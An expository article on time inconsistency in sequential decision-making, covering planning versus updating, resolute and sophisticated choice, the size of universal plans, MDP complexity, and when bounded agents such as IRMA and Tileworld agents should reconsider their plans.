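# Policy specification and time inconsistency for computationally bounded agents

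## Plans, policies and the disagreement between earlier and later selves

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, should act when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. Many textbook problems involve a single choice. When an agent faces a series of choices, it can decide at the start what to do in every situation it may meet, or it can decide in each situation as it comes. These two methods can lead to different actions, a mismatch that economists and philosophers call time inconsistency, or dynamic inconsistency. Since the 1950s they have studied it mainly in people whose preferences change as a temptation gets closer. A bounded agent, meaning one with limited memory and computing power, may also depart from its plans because its later self has thought for longer, or has thought of something its earlier self never considered. It is then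 not obvious which self's decision the agent should follow.

### A tree in which nothing goes wrong

Each morning a skipper reads her barometer and then chooses whether to sail. The reading is an observation, and sailing and staying in port are actions. She knows from long experience that out of every 100 mornings, the barometer is steady on 60 and falling on 40. Storms follow on 10 of the steady mornings and 30 of the falling ones. These figures make up her prior, the probabilities she uses to judge a plan before she sees the day's reading. On her prior, the chance of a storm is 40%. Sailing is worth 6 to her on a calm day and −12 in a storm, and staying in port is worth 0.

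The decision tree for this problem branches on the reading, then on her choice, then on the weather. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive. Here each sequence is one reading long, so she has four policies to compare.

| Policy | Average value, judged from the prior |
|---|---|
| Sail whatever the reading | −1.2 |
| Sail only if steady | 1.8 |
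| Sail only if falling | −3.0 |
| Never sail | 0 |

She could also skip the planning, wait for the reading and decide then. To do so she updates, which means that she replaces her prior with probabilities conditional on what she has seen. After a steady reading the chance of a storm is 1/6 and sailing is worth 3 on average. After a falling one it is 3/4 and sailing is worth −7.5. So she sails on a steady barometer and stays on a falling one, just as the best policy has it. (If she got up hoping to sail and stayed because the barometer fell, she has not changed her plan. The policy already covered that case.)

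The agreement is no accident of the numbers. Write $\pi$ for a policy, $o$ for an observation, $s$ for the state of the weather and $u$ for the value of the result. The value of a policy is then

$$V(\pi) = \sum_o P(o) \sum_s P(s \mid o)\, u(\pi(o), s).$$

Each observation has its own term in the sum, and the action $\pi(o)$ appears only in that term. The skipper therefore gets the largest total by making each term as large as she can, and the factor $P(o)$ does not affect which action does that. The best action for each observation is the one that is best under the probabilities $P(s \mid o)$, which is also the action she chooses when she updates and decides on the spot.

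Hammond's *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2026) sets out the standard way to evaluate a decision tree, starting at the tips and working back to the root. Each tip gets the expected utility (probability-weighted value) of its outcome. A fork decided by chance gets the average of its branches, and a fork decided by the agent gets the value of its best branch. Since the value at any fork depends only on what lies beyond it, an agent that repeats the calculation when it gets there reaches the same answer as at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* also reports a converse result by Hammond, that only a fully Bayesian agent, one that maximises expected utility and updates by conditioning, can plan to follow whichever path it ranks best at the outset.

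The skipper's later choice can differ from her plan if any of several easily overlooked conditions fails. She must value the results the same way at breakfast and at the quay, still remember the reading when she acts, and be able to calculate every term. Her decision tree must leave nothing out, and the chance of each reading must not depend on what she plans to do about it.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

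An agent is time-inconsistent when the plan it judges best at one time is no longer the one it judges best when the time comes to carry it out. Shefrin (2025) applies the term both to people who keep putting off a chore and to people who plan which risks to accept tomorrow, then change their minds as events unfold. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe an agent that, before acting, plans what to do next for each observation that might follow. It acts, makes one of those observations, and then does something other than what it planned. They call this an artifact of bad planning because the agent mispredicted its own behavior. One source of time inconsistency, they note, is a planning horizon of fixed length that moves forward with time. Suppose a crop gains value every day and the farmer cares only about today and tomorrow.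 On Monday the best plan is to harvest on Tuesday. On Tuesday the farmer also cares about Wednesday, so the best plan is to harvest then, and the farmer keeps postponing the harvest. A farmer who cares about every day up to a fixed last day plans on Monday to harvest on that last day and has no reason to change the plan later.

Homer's Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the Sirens, is the usual example of an agent deciding what to do when it foresees such a reversal. His first preference is to pass unbound and get home, his second is to get home after the humiliation of the ropes, and his last is to stay on the island for good. He knows that once he hears the song he will want to stay. Under *naive choice*, he treats every path through the tree as open to him, picks the best one and sails unbound, but then fails to carry out the rest of the plan and ends up on the island. Under *sophisticated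 choice*, he works backwards from a prediction of what he will choose after hearing the song. He takes that prediction as a fact about the world and picks the best of what remains, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Under *resolute choice*, he adopts the plan that looks best at the start and keeps to it at the later fork, even if another option looks better by then.

A sophisticated chooser is consistent in the textbook sense because it adopts only plans that it will carry out. Hammond gets consistency by construction, because he looks only at what an agent does on reaching each fork, which leaves no earlier intention for the behaviour to contradict. An agent can be consistent in either sense while its earlier and later selves disagree. Suppose someone would most like to play one game of online chess this evening, would rather play none than five, and knows that after one game he will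 want to go on to five. If he is sophisticated, he plans to play none and plays none. He would still gladly pay for a timer that cut the connection after the first game. The timer is a precommitment, a step taken now that binds, or is meant to bind, a later choice.

Resolute choice is meant to give the same benefit without the timer. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Edward McClennen, argued for it in 1990, partly to defend agents who violate the Bayesian axiom of Independence (roughly, that an outcome two gambles share should not affect which of them one prefers). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates the doctrine with a harder case, Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm.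 The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is nothing to gain by drinking, and a person who foresees this will struggle to form the intention. McClennen and David Gauthier answer that rationality is a property of how a person deliberates, not of each separate act. People who keep to plans they did well to adopt get the million, so they conclude that it is rational to drink.

Many philosophers find that conclusion hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory objects that if an agent prefers, all things considered, not to drink, it is unclear what choosing to drink could amount to. If the agent drinks because it cares about honouring its commitments, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and the agent prefers to drink after all. If the agent is not free to choose at the later node, resoluteness looks like a form of precommitment.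 The entry suggests that the disagreement may come down to how one interprets the decision tree. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of its later behaviour an agent can fix in advance.

### Where the disagreement comes from

In the oldest economic treatment, time inconsistency comes from the agent's preferences. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a consumer who gives each future pleasure a weight $\lambda(t-\tau)$ that depends on how far its date $t$ is from the present moment $\tau$. Suppose the weights are 1 for now, 0.6 for a year ahead and 0.5 for two years ahead. Offered 10 units of pleasure in one year or 15 in two, the consumer compares 6 with 7.5 and plans to wait. A year later the same offer compares 10 with 9, and the consumer takes the 10. The choice changes because the weights are measured from the present, which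 is now a year later, and not because of any unexpected change in tastes or knowledge. Strotz proved that the consumer will keep to such plans only if $\lambda(t) = k^t$ for some constant $k$, so that each further year shrinks a pleasure by the same proportion. He called people who do not notice the problem spendthrifts. People who do notice can precommit or can plan only what they will actually do, and he thought that under certainty they always prefer to precommit. (He had his own nine-month salary paid over twelve months, at a loss of interest.) They precommit less often than this suggests because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will also give something up to keep their options open.

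An agent whose preferences never change can have the same problem because of other people's expectations. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a floodplain. A government would like nobody to build there, but if houses are built, it will judge it best to protect them with dams and levees. The best plan from the start is to announce that there will be no levees. People can see that the government would abandon this plan once there were houses, so they build, and the government builds the levees. According to *Time Consistent Institutional Design*, the problem arises in general wherever people's present actions depend on what they expect later. In the skipper's formula, $P(o)$ now depends on $\pi$, because the chance of houses on the plain depends on what the government would do about them, and the terms of the sum no longer separate. A predictor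 can play the same role as the house-builders, as in the counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a coin toss decides whether an agent is asked to pay or is rewarded if it would have paid.

A bounded agent can depart from its plan without either of these causes. Even if its preferences stay the same and nobody is watching, it may have too many cases to list. The skipper can compare four policies in a minute, but no one can compare all the policies for a game of chess. Hammond points out that both players and programs stop their analysis long before the result is certain and estimate the value of the branches they have not examined. Each move leaves a smaller tree, which the player can search more deeply than when the plan was made. The later judgement is therefore usually better, and keeping to the plan can be a blunder. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, lost to the program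 Deep Fritz by making a queen move that allowed checkmate on the next turn. He said afterwards that he had first calculated the line five moves earlier and had rechecked it after every move since. Hammond suggests that Kramnik may have become fixed on the earlier plan and no longer saw the position in front of him.

Forgetting, by contrast, leaves the later self knowing less. Suppose the skipper reads a steady barometer at home, walks to the harbour and can no longer remember the reading. She now has only her prior, under which sailing is worth −1.2, so she stays in port even though her own best policy was to sail that morning.

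Then there is reasoning that the agent has not finished. The skipper's tree quietly assumed *logical omniscience*, the idealisation that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Real agents have *logical uncertainty*: they are unsure of facts that follow from what they already know but that they have not yet computed. Anyone who can divide has all the information needed to settle whether 1,000,003 is prime, yet few people could say without doing the divisions. Suppose the skipper has a chart and a tide table at dawn, and only at noon does she do the sum which tells her that the boat would run aground at the harbour mouth. She drops her plan to sail although she has observed nothing new. Her policy had no branch for the result of the sum, because a policy is a rule from observations to actions. Nor can she simply add one and give it a probability in the usual way, since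 standard probability theory assigns every logical truth a probability of one from the start. (Logical inductors, procedures that give mathematical sentences probabilities and improve them with more computing time, are one attempt to do better.)

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold the whole game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given sequence of button presses would do in a given game. The proof that planning and updating agree is about agents like him. Emmy lives inside her world and is smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.

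An agent can also complete its calculations correctly on a decision tree that is missing a branch. In Hammond's retelling of the Sirens story, naive sailors see a short route past the island that gets them home early and a detour that gets them home late, and they take the short one. Unlike the naive Ulysses, who knows what the song will do to him but plans as if he did not, these sailors have never heard of the Sirens. Working backwards through their tree could not have saved them. Economists call this failure to conceive of a possibility unawareness. Ulysses escapes it because the sorceress Circe tells him about the danger, then about stopping the crew's ears with wax, and then about the ropes. Each piece of advice enlarges his tree and changes which plan is best.

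## Why a complete policy cannot be written out

The skipper in the barometer example had only four policies to compare, because there were two possible readings and she had one decision to make. Now suppose that her barometer has ten marks, that she decides whether to sail on each of five mornings, and that she keeps every reading in a log. There are 10 possible logs on the first morning, 100 on the second, and 100,000 on the fifth. A complete policy must specify an action for each possible log.

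In general, if an agent can receive any of $|O|$ observations at each of $T$ steps, the number of observation histories is

$$N = |O| + |O|^2 + \dots + |O|^T,$$

and an agent with $|A|$ actions has $|A|^N$ deterministic policies (those that never toss a coin). For the skipper $N$ is 111,110, and $2^{111{,}110}$ is about $10^{33{,}447}$. Printed in full, that number would take up about ten pages.

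Her task is easier than the number of policies suggests, because she never has to compare whole policies. She can start from the last morning and work backwards, filling in one entry at a time. At one bit per entry, the table for five mornings fits in 14 kilobytes. The task becomes infeasible over longer periods because each extra morning multiplies $N$, the number of entries, by about ten. The table for twenty mornings has about $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ entries, and a computer that filled in a billion per second would need about 3,500 years to complete it.

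If the latest reading contains all the useful information in the log, she needs only one entry for each possible reading on each morning, or 50 entries for five mornings and 200 for twenty. The size of a complete policy therefore depends on how many situations the agent needs to tell apart.

### The dispute over universal plans

AI researchers argued about this in the late 1980s. A typical planning program of the time took a starting state and a goal and worked out a sequence of steps between them. The sequence was of little use to a robot if somebody moved things halfway through. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed giving the robot a *universal plan*, which starts from a goal alone and specifies a reaction for each situation the robot might encounter. The robot then selects its reactions according to what happens around it, including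 sabotage.

Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that such a plan would usually be too large to store. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to primitive actions, meaning actions that the robot can carry out at once. Stopping to think is not a primitive action. His argument is a count. A robot with $n$ yes-or-no sensors has $2^n$ possible situations, if the sensors vary independently. If it also has $a$ primitive actions and can take them in any combination, there are $(2^a)^{2^n}$ universal plans. Now suppose that an engineer wants to store a plan as a circuit of $g$ logic gates with two inputs each. There are 16 types of gate, and the engineer has to connect every gate input and every action to one of the gates or sensors. This allows at most

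$$16^g (g+n)^{2g+a}$$

different circuits. Each circuit stores one plan, so if there are to be enough circuits to go round, $g$ has to grow roughly as $2^n$. A ten-by-ten grid of black-and-white pixels counts as 100 sensors. By this formula a typical plan for it needs about $7 \times 10^{27}$ gates, even if the robot has a single action and must only decide whether to take it. For the same reason, rounding the robot's movements off to fewer possibilities does not make the plan manageable.

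This kind of count shows that most functions take a lot of memory to store. Useful plans might be exceptions, but Ginsberg gave examples suggesting that they often are not. Stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" involves more than 9!, or 362,880, situations. In another example, a baby keeps moving the first block while the builder fetches the second. The builder might carry both blocks together, start with the other one, or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice depends on many facts, such as whose baby it is. The problem is even worse in chess. A player who attacks the enemy queen can assume that the game will be easy to win if the opponent ignores the threat, and need not plan those moves, but a universal plan has to include all of them.

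Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the same count would prove vision impossible, since an arbitrary function of the pixels in an image also needs an exponentially large circuit. Real images are far from arbitrary, and he thought the same was true of the situations in which people act. To show this, he wrote a program called Blockhead, which copies a stack of lettered blocks. With 45 blocks there are about $10^{56}$ arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them. A circuit of only 152 gates makes its decisions and directs a simulated visual system that keeps a handful of markers on the scene. Blockhead puts one marker on the bottom block of the stack it is copying and finds another block with the same letter. It moves whatever is on top of that block to the table, puts the block in place, and moves the first marker up by one. These steps are the same whichever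 blocks were in the way, so the circuit can treat an enormous number of arrangements alike.

How much this proves depends on what one counts as part of the plan. Blockhead's visual system can find a block by its letter in one operation because it reads the simulation's own data about the blocks. Ginsberg had already complained about a similar shortcut in a solution by Nilsson, whose robot had a sensor for how much of "fruitcake" was finished. Blockhead's marker positions also serve as memory, so it can act differently even when the scene is the same. It is more like a short program that works out what to do as it runs than a table of reactions.

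Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) defends stored reactions as a way to trade storage space for time. He thought Ginsberg was too unwilling to use the space. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), he rejected the circuit estimate because it treats the sensors as independent. He pointed out that a world of $N$ blocks has about $N^N$ states, but his plans for it grow only as $N^3$. For nine blocks, that is 387 million states and a plan size proportional to 729. The plans are smaller because their rules contain variables, so one rule for clearing whatever sits on the block the robot needs works for every block.

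The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ginsberg never denied that an agent could prepare for all the reasonably likely contingencies. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished plans that give an action for every situation, which he objected to, from stored results of earlier planning that cover only some situations.

Jonsson and Backstrom (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, later showed that a problem's structure does not always make a compact plan possible. For some quite simple families of planning problems, no plan is small, quick to consult, and able to reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable. (Small and quick mean that the plan's size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) This result assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, a conjecture that nearly all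 complexity theorists accept.

The proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the solver has to find values for the variables that make every clause true. In the planning version, the agent sets each variable once and ticks off the clauses that its choices make true, with the goal of ticking every clause. All puzzles with the same number of variables can share one universal plan, because they differ only in which clauses start out ticked. If that plan were small and quick to use, it would solve every puzzle of its size quickly. Complexity theorists think this is impossible, even for a solver that gets a short hint prepared in advance for each size of puzzle. The argument applies however the plan was produced, so more preparation would not help.

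Dropping either requirement makes the problem easy. An agent can consult an enormous table quickly if the table is organized as a decision tree. Alternatively, it can carry a general planning program whose size does not grow with the problem, run it again before every step, and take only the first step of the plan it produces.

An agent that replans at every step may never reach its goal, even if each of its plans would work. Jonsson and Backstrom illustrate this with a formal example, which can be put in everyday terms. Suppose an agent has to lock a door in a room with a lamp. When the lamp is on, its planner returns a plan to switch the lamp off and then lock the door. When the lamp is off, the plan is to switch it on and then lock the door. Either plan would work if the agent carried out both steps, but an agent that replans after each step will switch the lamp on and off forever. This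 happens even though its preferences have not changed and it has neither forgotten nor learned anything that matters. Jonsson and Backstrom avoid the problem by using a planner that always finds the shortest plan, so that every step brings the goal closer.

### How hard the best policy is to find

In these planning problems the agent knows exactly what its actions will do. More often, an agent faces chance and sees only part of its situation. The standard model is the *Markov decision process*, in which the world is in one of a list of states, and each action moves it to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. If the agent gets only some evidence about the state, such as a barometer reading, the process is *partially observable*. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) worked out how hard it is to compute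 the best policy when the agent sees all of the state, part of it, or none of it. The table adds a later result for partially observable processes that have no last step.

| What the agent sees | Difficulty of finding the best policy | Consequence for planning ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | Solvable in polynomial time (P-complete) | The agent can work out and store one action per state and step |
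| Nothing | NP-complete | The plan is a single list of actions, but finding the best list is probably infeasible |
| Part of the state, for a fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete | The best policy is probably infeasible to find, and also to follow |
| Part of the state, with no last step | Undecidable | No algorithm can always tell whether a good enough plan exists |

Polynomial time means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-complete problems, and PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder still. The first row is less encouraging than it looks, because the size of the problem includes the list of states. Even in chess, where a player sees the whole board, the list of possible positions is far too long to write down. In the second row, a plan can be hard to find even when it is short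 enough to write out easily, such as a list of twenty actions.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also consider an agent with partial observation that can prepare for as long as it likes before the first step, but must then choose each action using a reasonable amount of time and memory. They find that such an agent most likely cannot follow an optimal policy in every problem of this kind. Even if someone with unlimited computing power worked out the best policy and gave it to the agent, the agent would therefore still, in the worst case, have no compact way to store it.

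When a problem has no last step, an agent cannot in general determine even whether any plan exists that succeeds with more than a given probability. An agent that discounts the future can avoid this by ignoring everything after some distant date, when the remaining rewards are too small to matter. It loses very little value, but still faces a long finite problem and the difficulties in the third row.

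Finding a policy that is guaranteed to be close to the best is also hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* identifies several versions of the problem in which a fast algorithm probably cannot guarantee a result within any fixed factor, or any fixed amount, of the best. These results concern the worst case, and some algorithms with impractical worst-case running times do well on many of the examples that researchers try. A bounded agent may therefore often find a good policy, but it will usually not know how far that policy is from the best one.

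### A short program in place of a table

The usual solution is to replace the table with a rule that generates its entries. The skipper might resolve to sail only when the barometer has been above a certain mark two mornings in a row. To follow this rule, she has to remember which of three things is true: the latest reading was low, there has been one high reading since the last low one, or there have been at least two. Computer scientists call a rule of this form a *finite controller*. It has a fixed number of memory states, each with an action attached, and each new observation moves it from one state to another. The skipper's controller gives an action for all 111,110 histories, and would still give one for every history if the season lasted for years.

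Ginsberg's count applies here too. With three memory states, ten readings and two actions, there are about $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ controllers, compared with $10^{33{,}447}$ policies. If she can use any computer program of up to 1,000 bits, she has fewer than $10^{302}$ programs to choose from. In either case she can implement almost none of the policies, and she has to hope that a good one is among those she can.

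The hope is often reasonable, but she may have trouble checking it. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) shows that choosing the best small policy is probably easier than choosing the best policy of any size, though still very hard. More surprisingly, even calculating the expected reward of a small policy the agent already has is complete for PP, a complexity class between NP and PSPACE. The policy may be short, but its value is an average over all the histories that could unfold under it, and keeping the policy small doesn't reduce their number.

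A person can write a program without knowing what it will do. Suppose the skipper resolves to sail on the fifth morning if the $10^{20}$th decimal digit of pi is even. Her resolution is short and definite, but she does not know whether it requires her to sail. Running a program is sometimes the only practical way to find out what it does, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever produce an answer.

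Some programs are much easier to verify. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 64 disks this takes about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ moves, but the instructions fit in one sentence: to move a pile, move everything above the bottom disk to the spare peg, move the bottom disk, and move the rest on top of it. Anyone can prove that this works without carrying out the moves. *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* (2012) describes work by Giménez and Jonsson on classes of planning problems like this, in which the solution can be exponentially long but a planner can always produce a compressed version quickly. In these cases the structure that makes the program short also lets its author reason about what it will achieve.

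Without such structure, an agent that adopts a program fixes its action for every history but does not know what most of those actions are. Its earlier self may have had good general reasons for approving the program, but never considered the particular action that the program now produces. The later self can see that action and may have an objection that the earlier self would have accepted at once. If the later self keeps to the plan anyway, it is trusting a program whose output the earlier self could not predict.

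At the extreme, the program might be "work out what is best when you get there", which is very short and covers every history. Nilsson suggested something like this when he allowed "plan" as one of the actions in a universal plan. Ginsberg answered that the plan then becomes a way of storing decisions the agent has already made. Even if we call such an instruction a complete policy, the later self still has to make all the remaining decisions.

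### Contracts with gaps in them

Two parties drawing up a contract have much the same task as an agent choosing a policy, since they must settle now what each will do in circumstances that may arise later. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves some of these circumstances out. *Incomplete Written Contracts* (Anderlini and Felli, 1994) treats a written contract as a computable function, which means a court must be able to take a description of what has happened and work out, in a finite number of steps, what each party owes. There are more functions than programs, so some ideal contracts cannot be written. In the paper's model, where two people share a risk, this limit alone does little harm, because a written contract can bring the parties as close as they like to the ideal result. But if the parties must also choose their contract by a computable procedure, a good contract may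 exist that they have no way of selecting.

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that gaps in the description need not leave the parties worse off. Suppose a buyer orders a machine that nobody has designed yet. The parties cannot describe it, but they may still be able to list what it could be worth to the buyer and what it could cost the seller, with a probability for each pair of figures, and write the contract in those terms. Once the design exists, both parties can see which figures apply, and they report them under rules that make lying unprofitable. Under these conditions they do as well as if they had described every possible machine in advance, although the result weakens if they cannot commit not to renegotiate. Maskin and Tirole add that most economic models of contracts already assume this much foresight, because without it the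 parties could not decide sensibly how much to invest.

An agent can apply the same idea to itself. A skipper sailing to an unfamiliar coast does not need to describe every harbour in advance. She can resolve to enter whichever one offers the best shelter for the fee, because she will know the shelter and the fee when she arrives.

A chess player has the opposite problem. Before the game he can list every possible payoff (a win, a draw or a loss), but in the middle of the game he can describe the position perfectly and still not know which payoff a given move leads to. The rule "play the move with the highest payoff" covers every position, but he cannot apply it. If he uses estimates instead, they will change as he calculates further, and his earlier and later selves may disagree again. Maskin and Tirole's reply therefore works for an agent that cannot describe the future but will be able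 to tell what it is worth, not for one that lacks the computing power to work out the payoff from the description. Their method of keeping the reports honest also relies on two parties who can contradict each other, and by move 20 the self that made the plan is no longer there to dispute what the later self reports.

### The cost of choosing first

Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, traces the difficulty to two faults in expected utility theory itself. The theory requires a prohibitive amount of computation. It also compares whole policies, so the agent must choose one before it does or sees anything, a problem Ortega calls the causal precedence of the policy choice.

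The skipper's five mornings illustrate how the second fault adds to the first. Suppose each day's sailing affects what is worth doing the next day, so she has to look ahead. If she fills in the whole table before the first morning, she works through 111,110 histories and later consults only five entries. If she waits for the first reading, nine-tenths of those histories can no longer happen, and she has 11,111 left to consider. Waiting does not make her choice worse here, though it could if other people were responding to her plan, as on the floodplain.

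Ortega started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which adapts optimally to any computable environment but which no computer can run. He had hoped that somebody could scale it down, but the published approximations he found worked only in very restricted domains or on toy problems, whereas spiders build webs and bees find food with hardly any resources. He concluded that the theory needed changing, and proposed an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as about its environment. The agent starts with probabilities over policies, revises them as it acts, and chooses its actions at random according to them. A penalty on the resources it uses limits how far it optimises. Ortega could prove that the method settles on the right behaviour, but only in what he describes as a very restricted case.

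An agent of this kind can start acting before it has finished choosing a policy. In a sense it already has one, because its rule for revising the probabilities determines how likely it is to take each action after any history. The designer chooses that rule in advance and so also chooses a policy, although nobody has worked out its entries.

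## When to reconsider a plan if thinking is costly

Most agents start acting long before they have a complete policy. On Monday, a lecturer may know that on Thursday she will teach until noon, buy a book on the way back and collect her child from school, but not what she will do in the hours in between. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) builds a theory of planning around such partial plans. In this theory, a plan records what the agent is going to do and saves the agent from thinking about most of the alternatives.

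A plan can leave gaps in time, or it can settle an end without settling the means. The lecturer has decided to buy the book, but not which route to take to the shop or how to pay. Such gaps are useful. If she later decides to spend all her cash on lunch, she can still buy the book with a card, but if she had planned to pay cash for it, she would have to change her plan. Details about the distant future also tend to go out of date before the agent can use them.

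An agent's past decisions narrow the ones she still has to make. Once she has agreed to attend a meeting, she only has to work out how to get there, and she can ignore invitations that clash with it. This saves her deliberation only if she leaves the plan alone most of the time, rather than asking herself every few minutes whether to go at all.

### A filter with an override

Bratman and colleagues turned this idea into an outline for a computer program, which later papers call IRMA. The program stores its beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of recipes for achieving different goals. Its reasoning has five parts.

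1. A *means-end reasoner* looks at each unfinished plan and proposes ways to complete it. It can leave this until the last moment at which the plan would still work.
2. An *opportunity analyser* proposes further options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings, such as an unexpected threat or bargain.
3. A *compatibility filter* compares each option with the existing plans and drops any that conflict with them.
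4. A *filter override*, running alongside the filter, checks the same options against a list of conditions that justify a second look. An option that meets one of them goes forward even if it conflicts with a plan.
5. *Deliberation* weighs up the options that remain, and the agent adds its choice to its plans.

An option that triggers the override only reopens the question. The agent may deliberate and then keep the plan it had.

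The filter must require much less computation than deliberation. It might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, which a computer can do quickly. Bratman and colleagues would also accept a rough filter that lets through some options that conflict with the plan and blocks some compatible ones.

Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment, illustrates the override. The robot sets out to fix a faulty screen by replacing the display tube, and brings a new tube. The table shows six things that could happen when Rosie arrives.

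| What the robot finds | What it does | What deliberation does, or would have done | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders | Replaces the plan with a much cheaper repair | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders | Changes the plan, but the gain is smaller than the cost of the time spent | No |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders | Leaves the plan as it was | No |
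| There is a spare tube on site, worse than the one it brought | Carries on | Would have left the plan as it was | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | Carries on | Would have changed the plan for a net gain | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would delay important work | Carries on | Would have changed the plan for a net loss | Yes |

In the last row, the robot installs the worse of two tubes although the better one is in the room. Bratman and colleagues do not count this as a fault in its design, because the better tube's advantage was too small to justify both thinking about it and switching to it. They call the robot *cautious* when it reconsiders because of an option that conflicts with its plan, and *bold* when it ignores such an option.

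No override can get every row right, because the robot would have to know in advance whether deliberating would lead to a worthwhile change, and if it knew that, it could switch without deliberating. A designer can only choose which mistakes the robot makes less often. If tubes are expensive, reconsidering whenever a cheaper repair turns up may be a good rule, even though the robot will sometimes waste time on a tube that is about to fail.

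Bratman and colleagues left open what conditions the override should contain. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, finds that the detailed proposals since then have been either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. He suggests that an agent should reconsider whenever it can tell, with almost no effort, that a conflicting option is good enough in some respect. For example, a person has booked a trip to New York to see a musical and then learns that a favourite artist is playing in Washington on the same dates. She knows at once how much she likes the artist, which is enough reason to reconsider before she has compared the two evenings or worked out what she would lose on the hotel. The rule will miss options whose merits take effort to see, but so will any other rule that takes so little effort to apply.

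A habit of not reconsidering plans may serve an agent well over a lifetime but badly on a particular occasion. This raises the question whether the agent is rational to keep to its plan on that occasion. At least for reflective people, Bratman defends a restricted version of the view that good habits justify the choices they produce. He conjectures that an unrestricted version may better suit the design of an artificial planner.

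### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends on how fast the world changes and how long the agent takes to think. Researchers have measured this in the Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear. In the original version, from 1990, an agent scores points by pushing tiles into the holes while avoiding obstacles.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version in which the agent scores by reaching a hole. They compared bold agents, which finish one plan before making another, with cautious agents, which reconsider often. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long the agent took to form a plan. They measured *effectiveness*, the agent's score divided by the highest score available in that run. Bold agents did better when the world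 changed slowly or planning took a long time. Cautious agents could do better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, ran a similar comparison with more extreme agents. Their bold agent replans only after finishing its plan, and their cautious agent replans before every move. The grid is 20 squares wide. A new hole appears every 60 to 240 ticks of the world's clock, lasts for 240 to 960 ticks, and is worth 10 points. Schut and Wooldridge varied the world's speed from 1 to 80 times the agent's and let planning take 0, 1, 2 or 4 of the agent's steps. They ran each setting 25 times, for 15,000 steps.

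When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds and the cautious agent did better once the speed passed about 28. At that speed a hole lasts for roughly 9 to 34 of the agent's moves, so an agent that never checks for changes while carrying out its plan will often arrive at a hole that has gone. The bold agent's lead in slow worlds is harder to explain, since it couldn't save time by planning less when planning took no time. Schut and Wooldridge say only that the result fits the intuition that one should keep to a plan while little is changing.

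When planning took four steps, the delay hurt the cautious agent most. It plans for four steps before each one it moves, so it needs 50 steps to reach a hole ten squares away, whereas the bold agent plans once and gets there in 14. If the world runs 28 times as fast as the agent, 50 steps take 1,400 ticks, longer than any hole lasts.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* also varied the degree of commitment, in a richer Tileworld where tiles and holes have shapes, the agent can run out of fuel, and there is more than one kind of goal. It tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 world speeds, with 51 runs for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every speed. The gap was largest at intermediate speeds and too small to be statistically significant at the slowest and fastest.

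Pollack explains this pattern by two losses that both grow as the world speeds up. In a slow world, there are few surprises to filter out, and the agent has time to consider them anyway. In a faster world, deliberation wastes more of the available time, but the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so it loses more when it filters out a good opportunity. The experiments therefore do not give a general speed at which an agent should become cautious. The crossover at 28 comes from a simple world where planning takes no time, and Pollack found no crossover in her world within the range she tested.

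### An agent that decides when to think

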